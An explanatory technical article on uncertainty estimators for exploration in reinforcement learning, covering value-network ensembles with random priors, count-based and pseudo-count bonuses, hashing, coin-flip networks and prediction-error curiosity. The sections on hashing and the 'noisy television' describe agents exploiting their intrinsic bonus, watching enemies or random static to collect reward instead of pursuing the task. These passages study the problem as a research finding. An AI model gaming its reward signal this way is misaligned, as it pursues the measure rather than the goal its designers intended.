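# Single-model uncertainty estimators in reinforcement learning and why they miss long-term uncertainty

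## Value uncertainty, novelty and the cost of ensembles

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Most agents estimate how much reward an action will bring in the long run. Because these estimates rest on limited data, it helps to measure how wrong they might be. The standard practical method is to train several value networks and see how far their estimates differ, which takes several times as much computation as training one. Other estimators need less computation because they use a single model. They include visit counts, curiosity bonuses and random network distillation, which scores a situation by how badly a trained network predicts the output of a fixed random one. But most of these methods measure how unfamiliar the present situation is, and an agent can be in a familiar situation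 without a good estimate of where its next action will eventually lead.

### Action-values and temporal-difference learning

At each time step the agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a next state $s'$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions given the state. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less: a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value. The action-value, or Q-value, is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Everything after the first reward is itself a discounted action-value, so the definition folds into one line, the Bellman equation:

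$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a')\,\right],$$

where $a'$ is the action that $\pi$ takes in $s'$.

The agent rarely knows the probabilities behind that expectation, so temporal-difference (TD) learning uses recorded transitions instead. For each transition, it computes a target, $y = r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, from the reward and the estimated value at the next state. It then adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared gap $(y - Q(s,a))^2$, treating the target as a constant. In practice, the target usually comes from an older copy of the weights, called the target network, which keeps training stable. Researchers call such a target bootstrapped because it uses one estimate to correct another. With $\gamma = 0.9$, no immediate reward and an estimate of 10 at the next state, the target is 9. If the 10 is wrong, the 9 is wrong too, and the error spreads to earlier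 states.

### Kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data and shrinks as more data arrive. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, which more data do not remove. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin. After a thousand tosses with five hundred heads, there is little doubt that the chance of heads is close to one half, but the next toss is still as unpredictable as before.

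An agent that treats randomness in returns as uncertainty about their average can keep choosing worse actions. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 or 0 on a fair coin toss and another always gives 0.9. An agent that knows this should always take the 0.9. If it instead draws a random outcome for each action and picks the higher draw, it takes the coin toss half the time and loses an average of 0.2 per round, forever. "Distributional" reinforcement learning, a family of methods that learn the full spread of returns, therefore does not by itself provide the uncertainty estimate that exploration needs, because the spread it learns comes from the randomness of the returns.

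*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of epistemic uncertainty, myopic uncertainty and value uncertainty. Myopic uncertainty concerns only a state-action pair and its immediate outcome. Value uncertainty concerns the action-value, so it depends on the policy and on everything that may happen later under that policy. For example, a driver may have travelled the road to a ferry port a hundred times without ever checking whether the ferry runs in winter. In January, the value of setting out on that familiar road is uncertain because the ferry may not be running. If the driver's policy is to turn off before the port, this uncertainty disappears because the value no longer depends on the ferry.

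### Deep exploration and the DeepSea grid

A toy problem shows that the distinction has large consequences for exploration. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes an $N$ by $N$ grid, which later work calls DeepSea. The agent starts each episode in the upper-left corner and drops one row per step, moving left or right as it falls, so an episode lasts exactly $N$ steps. Which of the two actions means "right" varies from cell to cell, and the agent has to learn this. Moving right from a cell on the diagonal gives a reward of $-0.01/N$. The bottom-right corner holds a chest containing either treasure, worth 1, or a bomb, worth −1, with equal prior probability. The agent reaches the chest only if it moves right on all $N$ steps. If there is treasure, the best policy collects 0.99.

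An agent that picks actions at random reaches the chest with probability $(1/2)^N$ per episode, so it needs about $2^N$ episodes to reach it once, or roughly a million for $N = 20$ and $10^{15}$ for $N = 50$. Dithering, the most common exploration method in practice, does no better. A dithering agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally takes a random one. On this grid, the small penalties along the diagonal lead it to estimate a higher value for going left.

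Rewarding the agent for immediate information does not help either. Once it has learned what each action does in the starting cell, a step to the right incurs a penalty and reveals nothing new at that step, so the agent stops going right. The 2017 paper gives the number of episodes needed as $2^N$ in the text but infinity in the summary table. Infinity looks correct, because an agent that permanently turns away from the diagonal has some chance of never seeing the chest.

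An agent that assumes treasure until it has evidence of a bomb finishes within $N$ episodes, because it goes right wherever it has learned which action that is, and each episode teaches it about at least one more cell on the diagonal. A randomised version draws one value function at random before each episode from those still consistent with its data, and acts on it until the episode ends. Half the draws have treasure in the chest, so about $2N$ episodes suffice. Osband and colleagues call this deep exploration, meaning exploration that follows a plan over many steps, even at a loss, to reach a place where there is something to learn. It requires an uncertainty estimate that reflects, at the top of the grid, what is still unknown at the bottom.

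### Ensembles of value networks

The two efficient agents above hold exact beliefs about a small table, which is infeasible when a neural network has to generalise over a vast number of states. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) replaced the exact beliefs with an ensemble. DQN, or deep Q-network, is the standard method for learning action-values with a neural network. Bootstrapped DQN keeps $K$ value functions, each starting from its own random weights. A random mask attached to each recorded transition determines which members train on it. "Bootstrapped" here refers to resampling the data, as in statistics, and is unrelated to bootstrapped targets. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one member at random and follows it for the whole episode.

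The variance of the $K$ estimates at a state-action pair then measures value uncertainty. It includes uncertainty beyond the next step because each member trains towards its own target. Suppose the agent has stepped from $s$ to $s'$ a thousand times without reward but has hardly explored beyond $s'$, where one member estimates the value at 0 and another at 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, their estimates at $s$ settle at 0 and 9. They still differ widely, as they should, because the value of the step depends on what lies beyond $s'$. If both had trained towards the average of 5, both would have settled at 4.5 and the variance would have vanished. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove a related lemma: fitting a Gaussian estimate to an independent, uncertain target by squared error gives the right mean but zero variance.

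An agent needs good uncertainty estimates and must also act on them consistently. In the 2016 experiments on chains of increasing length, Osband and colleagues also tested the same architecture with a new member drawn at every time step, and again with a majority vote over members, but neither version coped with long chains. On 49 Atari games, the full method reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average than DQN. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very sparse rewards, DQN received no reward in 200 million frames. The full method found the first key after 20 million frames but then failed to learn properly from that success.

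Bootstrapped ensembles can miss uncertainty when every reward so far has been zero, a problem examined in the 2018 paper by Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer. Every resampled dataset then contains only zeros, and all $K$ members may learn to predict zero everywhere, including places the agent has never been. If they do, the ensemble shows no uncertainty where there is most to discover. Random starting weights leave some variety between members, but nothing guarantees that it survives training. The paper shows the effect in a one-dimensional regression with eleven data points, ten of them zero and the last one at 5. A bootstrapped ensemble's predictions spread out to the right of the data, near the nonzero point, but show almost no spread to the left, however far one goes.

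Their remedy gives each member $k$ a second network $p_k$ with random weights that never change. The member's estimate is the sum of this prior function and the trainable network, and the TD loss applies to the sum:

$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} (f_{\theta^-} + p_k)(s',a') - (f_{\theta} + p_k)(s,a)\right)^2,$$

with $\theta$ the trainable weights and $\theta^-$ their older copy. Where there are data, the trainable part learns to cancel the prior, and the members converge. Where there are none, each member's estimate depends on its own prior and on how its trained part happens to generalise, so the estimates scatter, and some come out high enough to make a visit worthwhile. For linear models, with Gaussian noise added to the targets, the procedure yields exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. For deep networks no such guarantee holds.

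In experiments on a DeepSea-style grid that always holds treasure, with $K = 20$ ensemble members and grid sizes $N$ from 5 to 60, only the version with additive priors kept learning as the grid grew. Its learning time rose roughly as $N^3$. A version that instead pulled each member's weights back towards their starting values scaled much worse. The scale of the prior needs tuning. On a cart-pole task with sparse rewards, the agent could settle for doing nothing when the priors were small, and the effect of large priors took longer to fade.

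*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) proposes a single-network alternative but still uses this method as its baseline, with 20 ensemble members and 20 prior networks. On the grid of size 20, the baseline needed about 5,200 episodes, whereas dithering would need about a million.

### Avoiding actions and declining tasks

In exploration, high uncertainty is a reason to try an action. In offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset without further interaction, it is a reason to avoid one. Training favours the actions with the highest value estimates, but some of those estimates are high only by mistake, and the agent cannot try the actions to correct them. More data may not help if they come from a one-sided source. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give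 the example of a machine that wears out. If a cautious operator always replaces it early, even a long log shows almost nothing about what happens when the operator waits.

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, dealt with this by training $K$ networks and using the lowest of their $K$ estimates in the TD target. When the networks disagree widely, the lowest estimate is far below the average, so the method automatically penalises poorly known actions. The researchers confirmed that random actions received a larger penalty than actions from the policy that had collected the data. With enough networks, this simple change beat the previous best method on several standard simulated-robot datasets.

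Chenreddy and Delage object that ensembles often conflate epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty. This criticism seems fairer of plain ensembles than of bootstrapped ones. In their 2018 comparison of methods, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer likewise mark plain ensembles as failing under noise and bootstrapped ensembles as handling it.

An agent can also use its uncertainty to reject tasks. Zanger and colleagues tested this in a grid world with four coloured doors, where the agent earns 1 each time it opens a door of the requested colour. The training data came from a policy that was competent when the door was on the south or west wall and followed a random network when it was on the north or east. At the start of each episode, the agent saw six candidate colours, rejected the four with the highest uncertainty and had to attempt one of the remaining two. Most combinations of layout and colour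 occurred in the data, so unfamiliarity alone predicted poorly which tasks would go badly. On the largest grid, an agent that rejected tasks at random averaged a return of 3.39. Agents using ensembles with prior functions averaged 4.64 with 3 members, 6.09 with 15 and 6.53 with 35.

### What $K$ members cost

If the members' estimates are independent draws from a Gaussian, a variance computed from $K$ of them has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, which is 100% for 3 members, 38% for 15 and 24% for 35. Precision improves slowly with $K$, while separate networks need $K$ times the weights and $K$ times the gradient computation of one, plus $K$ target networks. Prior functions add another $K$ networks to store and evaluate, though not to train.

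The extra computation hardly matters for the tiny networks in the DeepSea experiments, and members can train in parallel on separate machines, but it does matter for large models. The usual way to reduce it is to share most of the network and split only the last layers into $K$ heads. With 10 heads, the Atari version of bootstrapped DQN took less than 20% more time than plain DQN. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that sharing makes the heads less diverse, and the method depends on that diversity. To save computation, their Atari agent also trained every head on all of the data, so it didn't use the bootstrap resampling that gives the method its name.

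Offline learning has produced the most extreme numbers. An and colleagues needed 500 networks for stable learning on one dataset, which records a simulated hopping robot. Part of the reason lies in the use of the minimum. For Gaussian estimates with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, they approximate the expected minimum as

$$m - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{K - \pi/8}{K - \pi/4 + 1}\right)\sigma,$$

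where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and $\pi$ is the ordinary constant. The penalty comes to about $0.6\sigma$ for 2 members, $1.6\sigma$ for 10 and $3.0\sigma$ for 500. Going from 10 networks to 500 thus roughly doubles the caution, a remarkably expensive way to turn up a coefficient.

The other part is a lack of diversity. An and colleagues found that the members' estimates tended to rise and fall together as the action moved away from the data in certain directions, so their spread stayed small and some poorly known actions escaped the penalty. Adding a loss term that pushes apart the members' gradients with respect to the action cut the number of networks to as little as a tenth, but computing those gradients adds overhead. According to *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022), the diversified ensemble used more memory than the plain one despite having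 fewer members, and training with larger batches allowed small ensembles without the extra term. Large ensembles were still in use in 2026, when Chenreddy and Delage cited the computation and memory they require as a reason to seek a replacement.

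## Counting visits, from tables to neural networks

In an environment with few states, an agent can measure its uncertainty by counting its visits to each state, or to each state-action pair, and steer towards low counts. *Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun, 1992) distinguishes undirected exploration, which picks actions at random, from directed exploration, which uses what the agent has recorded about its own learning, such as these counts. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still divides the field this way.

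### Why the bonus shrinks with the square root

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$ on $n$ occasions. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average reward so far is within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the true mean with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $\delta = 0.05$, that margin is 0.43 after 10 tries and 0.043 after 1,000, so a hundred times more data makes it ten times smaller. Because the margin shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the bonus is set to $\beta/\sqrt{n}$, where $\beta$ is a constant that controls its size. The agent adds the bonus to its estimate and takes the action with the highest total. That action is close to the best if its margin is narrow, and the agent learns something by trying it if the margin is wide.

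If the bonus shrinks faster than the statistical error, an agent with bad luck early on can permanently abandon a good action. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that no agent whose bonus stays below $\beta/n$ can guarantee near-optimal behaviour. After 10,000 tries, the statistical error is still of the order of 1/100, but $1/n$ has fallen to 1/10,000.

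### Planning with the bonus

Choosing the highest total is enough when actions have no later consequences. Otherwise, the agent also has to account for uncertainty further ahead. Strehl and Littman (2008) did this with an algorithm called model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus (MBIE-EB), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*.

The agent counts how often it has taken $a$ in $s$, written $n(s,a)$, and how often it then arrived in each $s'$, written $n(s,a,s')$. From these records it builds a model of the environment. The model's reward $\hat R(s,a)$ is the average reward so far, and its transition probability $\hat T(s'|s,a)$ is $n(s,a,s')/n(s,a)$. The agent then adds the bonus to the model's rewards and solves

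$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat T(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'} \tilde Q(s',a') + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

for all pairs at once. It can do so by value iteration: start from any set of values, compute the right-hand side, put the results back in, and repeat. Each round shrinks the remaining error by at least the factor $\gamma$. Pairs that the agent has never tried get $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest value possible when rewards are at most 1, which is a form of first-visit optimism. The agent takes the action with the highest $\tilde Q$, updates its counts and solves the equations again.

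Because the bonus is inside the equation, planning carries it back over many steps. For example, suppose an agent has tried each of the five forward steps in a corridor 10,000 times without reward. At the far end is an action that it has tried only once and that ends the episode. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this action has a value of 1 from its bonus alone. One step earlier the value is $0.01 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.91$, and at the start of the corridor it is still 0.63. The agent can also take a second action at the start, which ends the episode at once. It has tried this action 10,000 times without reward too, so its value is 0.01. The agent therefore walks down the familiar corridor to try the action at the end, even though the bonus for the first step is only 0.01.

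The bonus has to cover errors in the transitions as well as in the rewards. Let $V^*(s')$ be the highest value achievable from $s'$. A single sample of $r + \gamma V^*(s')$ can fall anywhere between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so Hoeffding's margin widens by that factor. Strehl and Littman accordingly set

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2SAm}{\delta}},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $m$ is the number of tries after which the agent stops updating its model of a pair. With this choice, $\tilde Q$ stays at or above the true optimal action-value everywhere, with probability at least $1-\delta/2$. The estimate is often far above it, partly because adding standard deviations along a path overstates the uncertainty of the sum, an excess that later methods reduce by adding variances.

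The guarantee follows from this optimism. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on all but

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{S^2 A}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6}\right)$$

time steps, where $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithms. The proof considers what the agent's plan is likely to meet. If the plan probably stays among pairs tried at least $m$ times, the model is accurate there, and a plan that looks best in an optimistic model is close to the best in reality. Otherwise the agent has a fair chance of soon reaching a pair it has tried less often. That can't happen indefinitely, because there are only $SA$ pairs and each needs only $m$ tries. The theorem limits how many poor steps there are but not when they occur, since an agent may reach some part of the environment arbitrarily late.

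The bound grows polynomially with the number of states, whereas dithering can need exponentially many episodes. But the bound is very loose. For 100 states, 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it comes to $4 \times 10^{13}$ steps, or more than a thousand years at a thousand steps per second. Strehl and Littman found that the algorithm worked better in practice with $m$ very large or infinite, so that it never stopped updating its model.

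### Where the guarantees now stand

Later work narrowed the gap between the proven bounds and the best possible ones. One would expect a model to help an agent spread what it learns, so Szita and Szepesvári, in *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds*, found it strange that the best known bounds for agents with a model grew with the square of the number of states, while a method without a model had a bound that grew almost linearly.

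The most recent result comes from Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*. They object to adding a bonus to an estimated reward because the estimate is least reliable exactly where the bonus is large, and planning spreads the error. Their agent mixes the two quantities instead. It plans with the reward

$$(1-P)\,\hat r + P\,\mathcal{E}, \qquad P = \mathcal{E}/\mathcal{E}_{\max},$$

where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward, $\mathcal{E}$ the epistemic uncertainty about the pair and $\mathcal{E}_{\max}$ its largest value. Suppose $\hat r = 0.8$, $\mathcal{E} = 1/\sqrt{n}$ and $\mathcal{E}_{\max} = 1$, leaving out a scaling factor. After one try the agent ignores the estimated reward and plans with 1. After 4 tries it plans with 0.65 and after 100 with 0.73. An additive bonus with $\beta = 1$ would give 1.8, 1.3 and 0.9.

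The uncertainty term $P\mathcal{E}$ in this example shrinks as $1/n$, the rate that Kolter and Ng ruled out. Ma and Lee's theorem appears to escape that result because it chooses the scaling factor to suit the accuracy required, where Kolter and Ng held the multiplier fixed. The theorem puts the number of poor steps at

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3} + \frac{S^2A}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2}\right).$$

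In the example with 100 states, this bound is $8 \times 10^7$, about 500,000 times smaller than the MBIE-EB bound. When $\varepsilon$ is at most $1/(S(1-\gamma))$, it matches the known lower bound for any algorithm, up to constants and logarithms. Ma and Lee believe theirs is the first algorithm to achieve this in discounted problems without resets, using only the experience the agent collects as it acts. But the theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and the agent still solves its whole model at every step.

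### What images take away

An Atari screen has 210 by 160 pixels with 128 possible values each, and an agent rarely sees the same screen twice. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road, and the cars are in different places at each successful crossing. A table of visit counts would record each crossing as the first. Nearly every screen would have a count of zero and so get the same bonus.

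Agents with neural networks also usually lack the model that MBIE-EB uses for planning. Strehl, Li and Littman (2012) identify the computation needed to solve the model repeatedly as the obstacle to using such algorithms on large problems, even where a table exists. Without a model, deep agents add the bonus to the reward of each recorded step and rely on ordinary training to pass it back to earlier states. Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) note in *#Exploration* that a new bonus therefore spreads slowly, through the experience the agent happens to collect, whereas MBIE-EB spreads it through the whole table before the next action. They add that a deep agent receives a bonus only after it has reached a new state, so at first it still depends on undirected exploration. Later methods such as E-values were designed to improve learning from bonuses without a model.

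### Pseudo-counts from a density model

Bellemare and colleagues replaced the table with a density model, which assigns a probability to each screen and learns from every screen the agent sees. They recovered a count from the way one more observation changes that probability. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it and $\rho'$ the probability immediately afterwards. If the model behaved like a table in which the screen had appeared $\hat N$ times among $\hat n$ observations, then

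$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}.$$

These are two equations in two unknowns. Substituting $\hat N = \rho \hat n$ into the second gives $\hat n = (1-\rho')/(\rho'-\rho)$, and hence the pseudo-count

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

With a real table, the formula recovers the true count. If a state has appeared 3 times in 10 observations, $\rho$ is 3/10, $\rho'$ is 4/11 and the formula returns 3. For a rare screen, the pseudo-count depends almost entirely on the relative increase in probability. If one more observation raises the probability from 0.0010 to 0.0012, an increase of a fifth, the pseudo-count is about 5. If it raises the probability a hundredfold, from 0.000001 to 0.0001, the pseudo-count is about 0.01. Bellemare and colleagues used the bonus $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}$, which comes to 0.02 for the first of these screens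 and 0.35 for the second.

Similar screens share statistical structure in the model, so seeing one raises the pseudo-counts of others. On Freeway, the pseudo-count for reaching the top of the screen was almost zero at the first crossing and grew with the number of crossings, even though the cars had moved. By the end, the chicken had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times, but both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these figures, and their ratio was also wrong.

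The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, the game on which plain DQN had scored nothing. Within 50 million frames, a DQN agent with the bonus learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames. The agent's training targets also included the actual return from the rest of the episode, which can carry a late reward back to early steps in a single update. This change improved results even without the bonus, so the gains did not come from the bonus alone.

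How the agent learns from the bonus matters. When the same researchers added it to A3C, a method that does not reuse stored experience, the agent failed to do meaningfully better than random play on 10 of 60 Atari games, down from 15 without the bonus. But Tang and colleagues report that after 50 million steps this agent averaged only 142 points on Montezuma's Revenge, against 3,439 for the DQN agent with pseudo-counts. They attribute the difference to DQN's reuse of rare rewards.

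Density models are also awkward to use. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) used PixelCNN, a much stronger image model, but the theory still required that training on a screen never lower its probability and that the model learn more slowly over time. The model must also output normalised probabilities and train exactly once on each visit, which rules out training in batches.

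### Hashing

Tang and colleagues kept the table but grouped similar states together. Their hash function gives each state a short binary code, and the agent counts how often each code occurs. In the simplest version, SimHash, the code consists of the signs of the entries of $A\,g(s)$, where $g(s)$ is the state written as a vector and $A$ is a matrix of random Gaussian numbers with $k$ rows. Each row defines a random plane through the origin, and the corresponding bit records which side of the plane the state is on. States whose vectors point in similar directions usually fall on the same side of each plane and so share a code.

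The number of bits $k$ sets how coarse the count is. A random plane separates two vectors one degree apart with probability 1/180. Two states with such vectors therefore share a full code with probability 91% for 16 bits, 24% for 256 and 6% for 512. On the Atari game Frostbite, the agent scored 3,326 with 16 bits, 4,683 with 256 and 1,117 with 512. At 512 bits, trivial details of the image changed the code, so almost every state was counted as new.

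Comparing raw pixels is a poor way to judge how similar two images are, so Tang and colleagues also tried hand-designed image features and the codes produced by an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. They trained the agents with TRPO, which, like A3C, does not reuse old experience. The average scores after 50 million steps were as follows.

| Method | Frostbite | Venture | Montezuma's Revenge |
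|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without a bonus | 2,869 | 121 | 0 |
| Hashed pixels | 4,683 | 263 | 0 |
| Hashed hand-designed features | 3,150 | 616 | 238 |
| Hashed autoencoder codes | 5,214 | 445 | 75 |
| DQN with pseudo-counts | 1,450 | 369 | 3,439 |

Another experiment on Montezuma's Revenge tested which features belong in the code. Tang and colleagues built a code by hand from the game's memory, including the room number and the player's position on a coarse grid. Agents using it averaged 5,661 points after 1,000 training iterations. When the code also included the positions of enemies in the first two rooms, the average fell to 1,672. Enemy movements kept producing new codes, so the agent collected bonuses by watching from a distance instead of moving on to other rooms. With random numbers in place of the enemy positions, the average was 3,112. The counts were exact in all three cases, but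 a state can be new without being relevant to future reward.

### Coin-flip networks

*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) estimates visit counts without a density model or a hash table. Each time the agent visits a state, it draws a random label of $d$ signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and stores the label with the state. A network learns to predict the labels from the states by minimising squared error. Since repeated visits to a state have different labels, the network can't match them all, and its best prediction is their average.

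The size of that average reveals the count. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the signs drawn for one output over $n$ visits, with average $z_n$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[z_n^2] = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[x_i x_j] = \frac{n}{n^2} = \frac{1}{n}.$$

Each of the $n$ terms with $i=j$ equals 1, because it is the square of a sign. The other terms average to zero, because two independent signs agree as often as they disagree. With two visits, for example, the average of the two signs is $+1$ or $-1$ half the time and 0 otherwise, so its square averages one half. The bonus $1/\sqrt{n}$ is then approximately $\sqrt{\|f(s)\|^2/d}$, where $f(s)$ is the network's output.

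A single squared average is noisy, and averaging over $d$ signs divides the variance by $d$. For a state with many visits, the relative standard error of the estimated $1/n$ is about $\sqrt{2/d}$, or 32% for 20 signs. Precision improves at the same slow rate as in an ensemble of value networks, but each extra sign requires one more output instead of one more network. Lobel and colleagues prove that no other random label with mean 0 and variance 1 gives a less noisy estimate.

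The derivation assumes that the network has fitted its data, which takes time. An untrained output near zero would also imply a huge count, when a new state should have a small one. Lobel and colleagues therefore add a fixed random network to the output, like the prior functions in ensembles, and scale it so that a new state starts with a pseudo-count of about 1. They also train more often on states with low estimated counts, since frequently visited states would otherwise dominate. The method doesn't depend on the type of input. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) applies it to pairs of prompts and responses, and *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) applies it to tree search in language-model reasoning.

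To check the counts, Lobel and colleagues used a grid of 42 by 42 cells that the agent saw only as images. After 100,000 steps, the coin-flip bonus closely followed the true $1/\sqrt{n}$. PixelCNN gave the same bonus to states visited once and states visited 25 times. The bonus from random network distillation followed the trend better than PixelCNN's, but it scattered widely and fell too fast at high counts. Agents using it still learned the task about as well as those using coin flips. The more accurate count helped only when the researchers made some of the agent's moves random.

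On simulated robot tasks with sparse rewards, coin flips beat random network distillation in 6 of 9 settings with a robot arm, tied in one, and beat it in 4 of 5 tasks with a walking robot or a robotic hand. On the standard version of Montezuma's Revenge, coin flips, PixelCNN and random network distillation performed similarly. As the game became noisier, coin flips again outperformed random network distillation.

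Lobel and colleagues say that methods based on value uncertainty, including ensembles, are promising but do worse in practice than bonuses, though their experiments did not include an ensemble. Their network, like the main version of hashing, counts only states, whereas MBIE-EB counts state-action pairs. An untried action in a familiar state therefore earns no bonus of its own, and the agent has no special reason to take it until it has done so once and reached a new state.

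## Prediction error as a measure of novelty, 2015–2018

A neural network usually predicts well on inputs that resemble its training data and badly on others. If an agent keeps training a network on what it observes, the network's error on a new observation indicates how little similar data the agent has collected. A high error can therefore stand in for a low visit count, without a density model or a hash table. But a network can also predict badly for reasons other than a lack of data, and the designs of 2015 to 2018 differ mainly in how many of these reasons they exclude.

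### The error of a dynamics model

Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Deep Predictive Models*, used the error of a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. When they trained it to predict raw Atari screens, nearly every time step received the same bonus. They therefore compressed each screen with an autoencoder first and had a small network $M$ predict the code of the next screen. With $\sigma(s)$ for the code of state $s$, the error is

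$$e(s,a) = \|\sigma(s') - M(\sigma(s),a)\|^2.$$

The method divides the prediction error $e$ by the largest error so far to get $\bar e$, then adds the bonus $\beta\,\bar e/(tC)$ to the game's reward, where $t$ is the number of steps taken and $\beta$ and $C$ are constants.

Dividing by $t$ makes the bonus fade on a fixed schedule, whatever the agent has learned. For the same $\bar e$, a transition first met at step 1,000,000 earns a hundredth of the bonus it would have earned at step 10,000. The schedule limits the damage from errors that never shrink, but it leaves little reward for late discoveries.

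Stadie and colleagues tested the bonus on 14 Atari games, with three runs of 5 million steps per game. They added it to a DQN agent in two versions, one with an autoencoder trained in advance and one with an autoencoder retrained as the agent learned. The second version raised the score on Seaquest from 2,106 to 4,472 and on Bowling from 68 to 133. On Q\*bert both versions lowered the score, from 4,649 to about 3,300. The background of that game changes colour after the first level, and the model adapted so slowly that almost every state looked equally new. On Montezuma's Revenge every agent scored zero. Stadie and colleagues write that the bonus gave the fastest learning on 7 of the 14 games, but the scores in their appendix show only 6, even counting the better version for each game.

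Using prediction error to measure novelty treats every wrong prediction as a fault of the model. In an environment with random events, even a perfect model makes some wrong predictions.

### The noisy television

The standard example of this problem is a television that shows random static. Suppose one pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability at each step. The best possible prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25, however long the model trains. If the rest of the environment is predictable, the error there falls towards zero as the model learns, so the television eventually gives the highest bonus. An agent that maximises the bonus will stay in front of the television, because the bonus rewards aleatoric uncertainty as if it were epistemic.

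*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) introduced the intrinsic curiosity module, which tries to avoid the problem by leaving the television out of what the model predicts. An agent should attend to things it controls, such as its own position, and things that affect it, such as another vehicle. It can ignore everything else, such as leaves moving in a breeze.

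To find features that make this distinction, Pathak and colleagues trained an inverse model. It receives the features $\phi(s)$ and $\phi(s')$ of two successive states and predicts which action the agent took between them. Training adjusts the feature network $\phi$ as well as the prediction. The movement of the leaves contains no clue about the action, so nothing in the training encourages $\phi$ to represent it. A forward model then takes $\phi(s)$ and the action and predicts the next features, $\hat\phi(s')$. The bonus is its error,

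$$r^{i} = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\|\hat\phi(s') - \phi(s')\|^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets the scale. All the parts train together. Without the inverse model, $\phi$ could map every screen to the same constant, which is perfectly predictable and useless.

Pathak and colleagues tested their method mainly in a nine-room maze in the 3D game Doom, and ran no Atari experiments. The game rewarded the agent only for reaching a goal at least 270 steps away. An A3C agent always reached the goal with the bonus but never learned to reach it without the bonus. When it started 350 steps away, the agent with the bonus succeeded in two runs out of three. The researchers then covered 40% of the image with white noise. The agent with the inverse model still solved the 270-step task. An agent that predicted raw pixels had solved this task without the noise, but did much worse with it.

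In Super Mario Bros., an agent whose only reward was the bonus got through more than 30% of the first level. It then reached a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. The agent kept falling in, and it had no signal that the level continued on the other side, because the bonus depends on states the agent has already reached.

The white noise in the Doom test did not depend on the agent's actions. If the agent can change the picture on the television with a remote control, the inverse model has to use the picture to predict whether the agent pressed the button. $\phi$ therefore represents the picture, whose unpredictability again causes prediction error.

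In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this case in another nine-room maze. Agents without a bonus never found the goal, while agents with one typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training.

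The same study compared feature networks on 48 Atari games, training agents on the bonus alone. Agents using the inverse model's features scored higher than random play in 75% of the games. Surprisingly, agents using an untrained network with fixed random weights did so in 70%.

### Random network distillation

Later that year, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) published *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, which also uses a fixed random network but drops the dynamics model that predicts what will happen next. A second network learns to reproduce the random network's output for the current observation.

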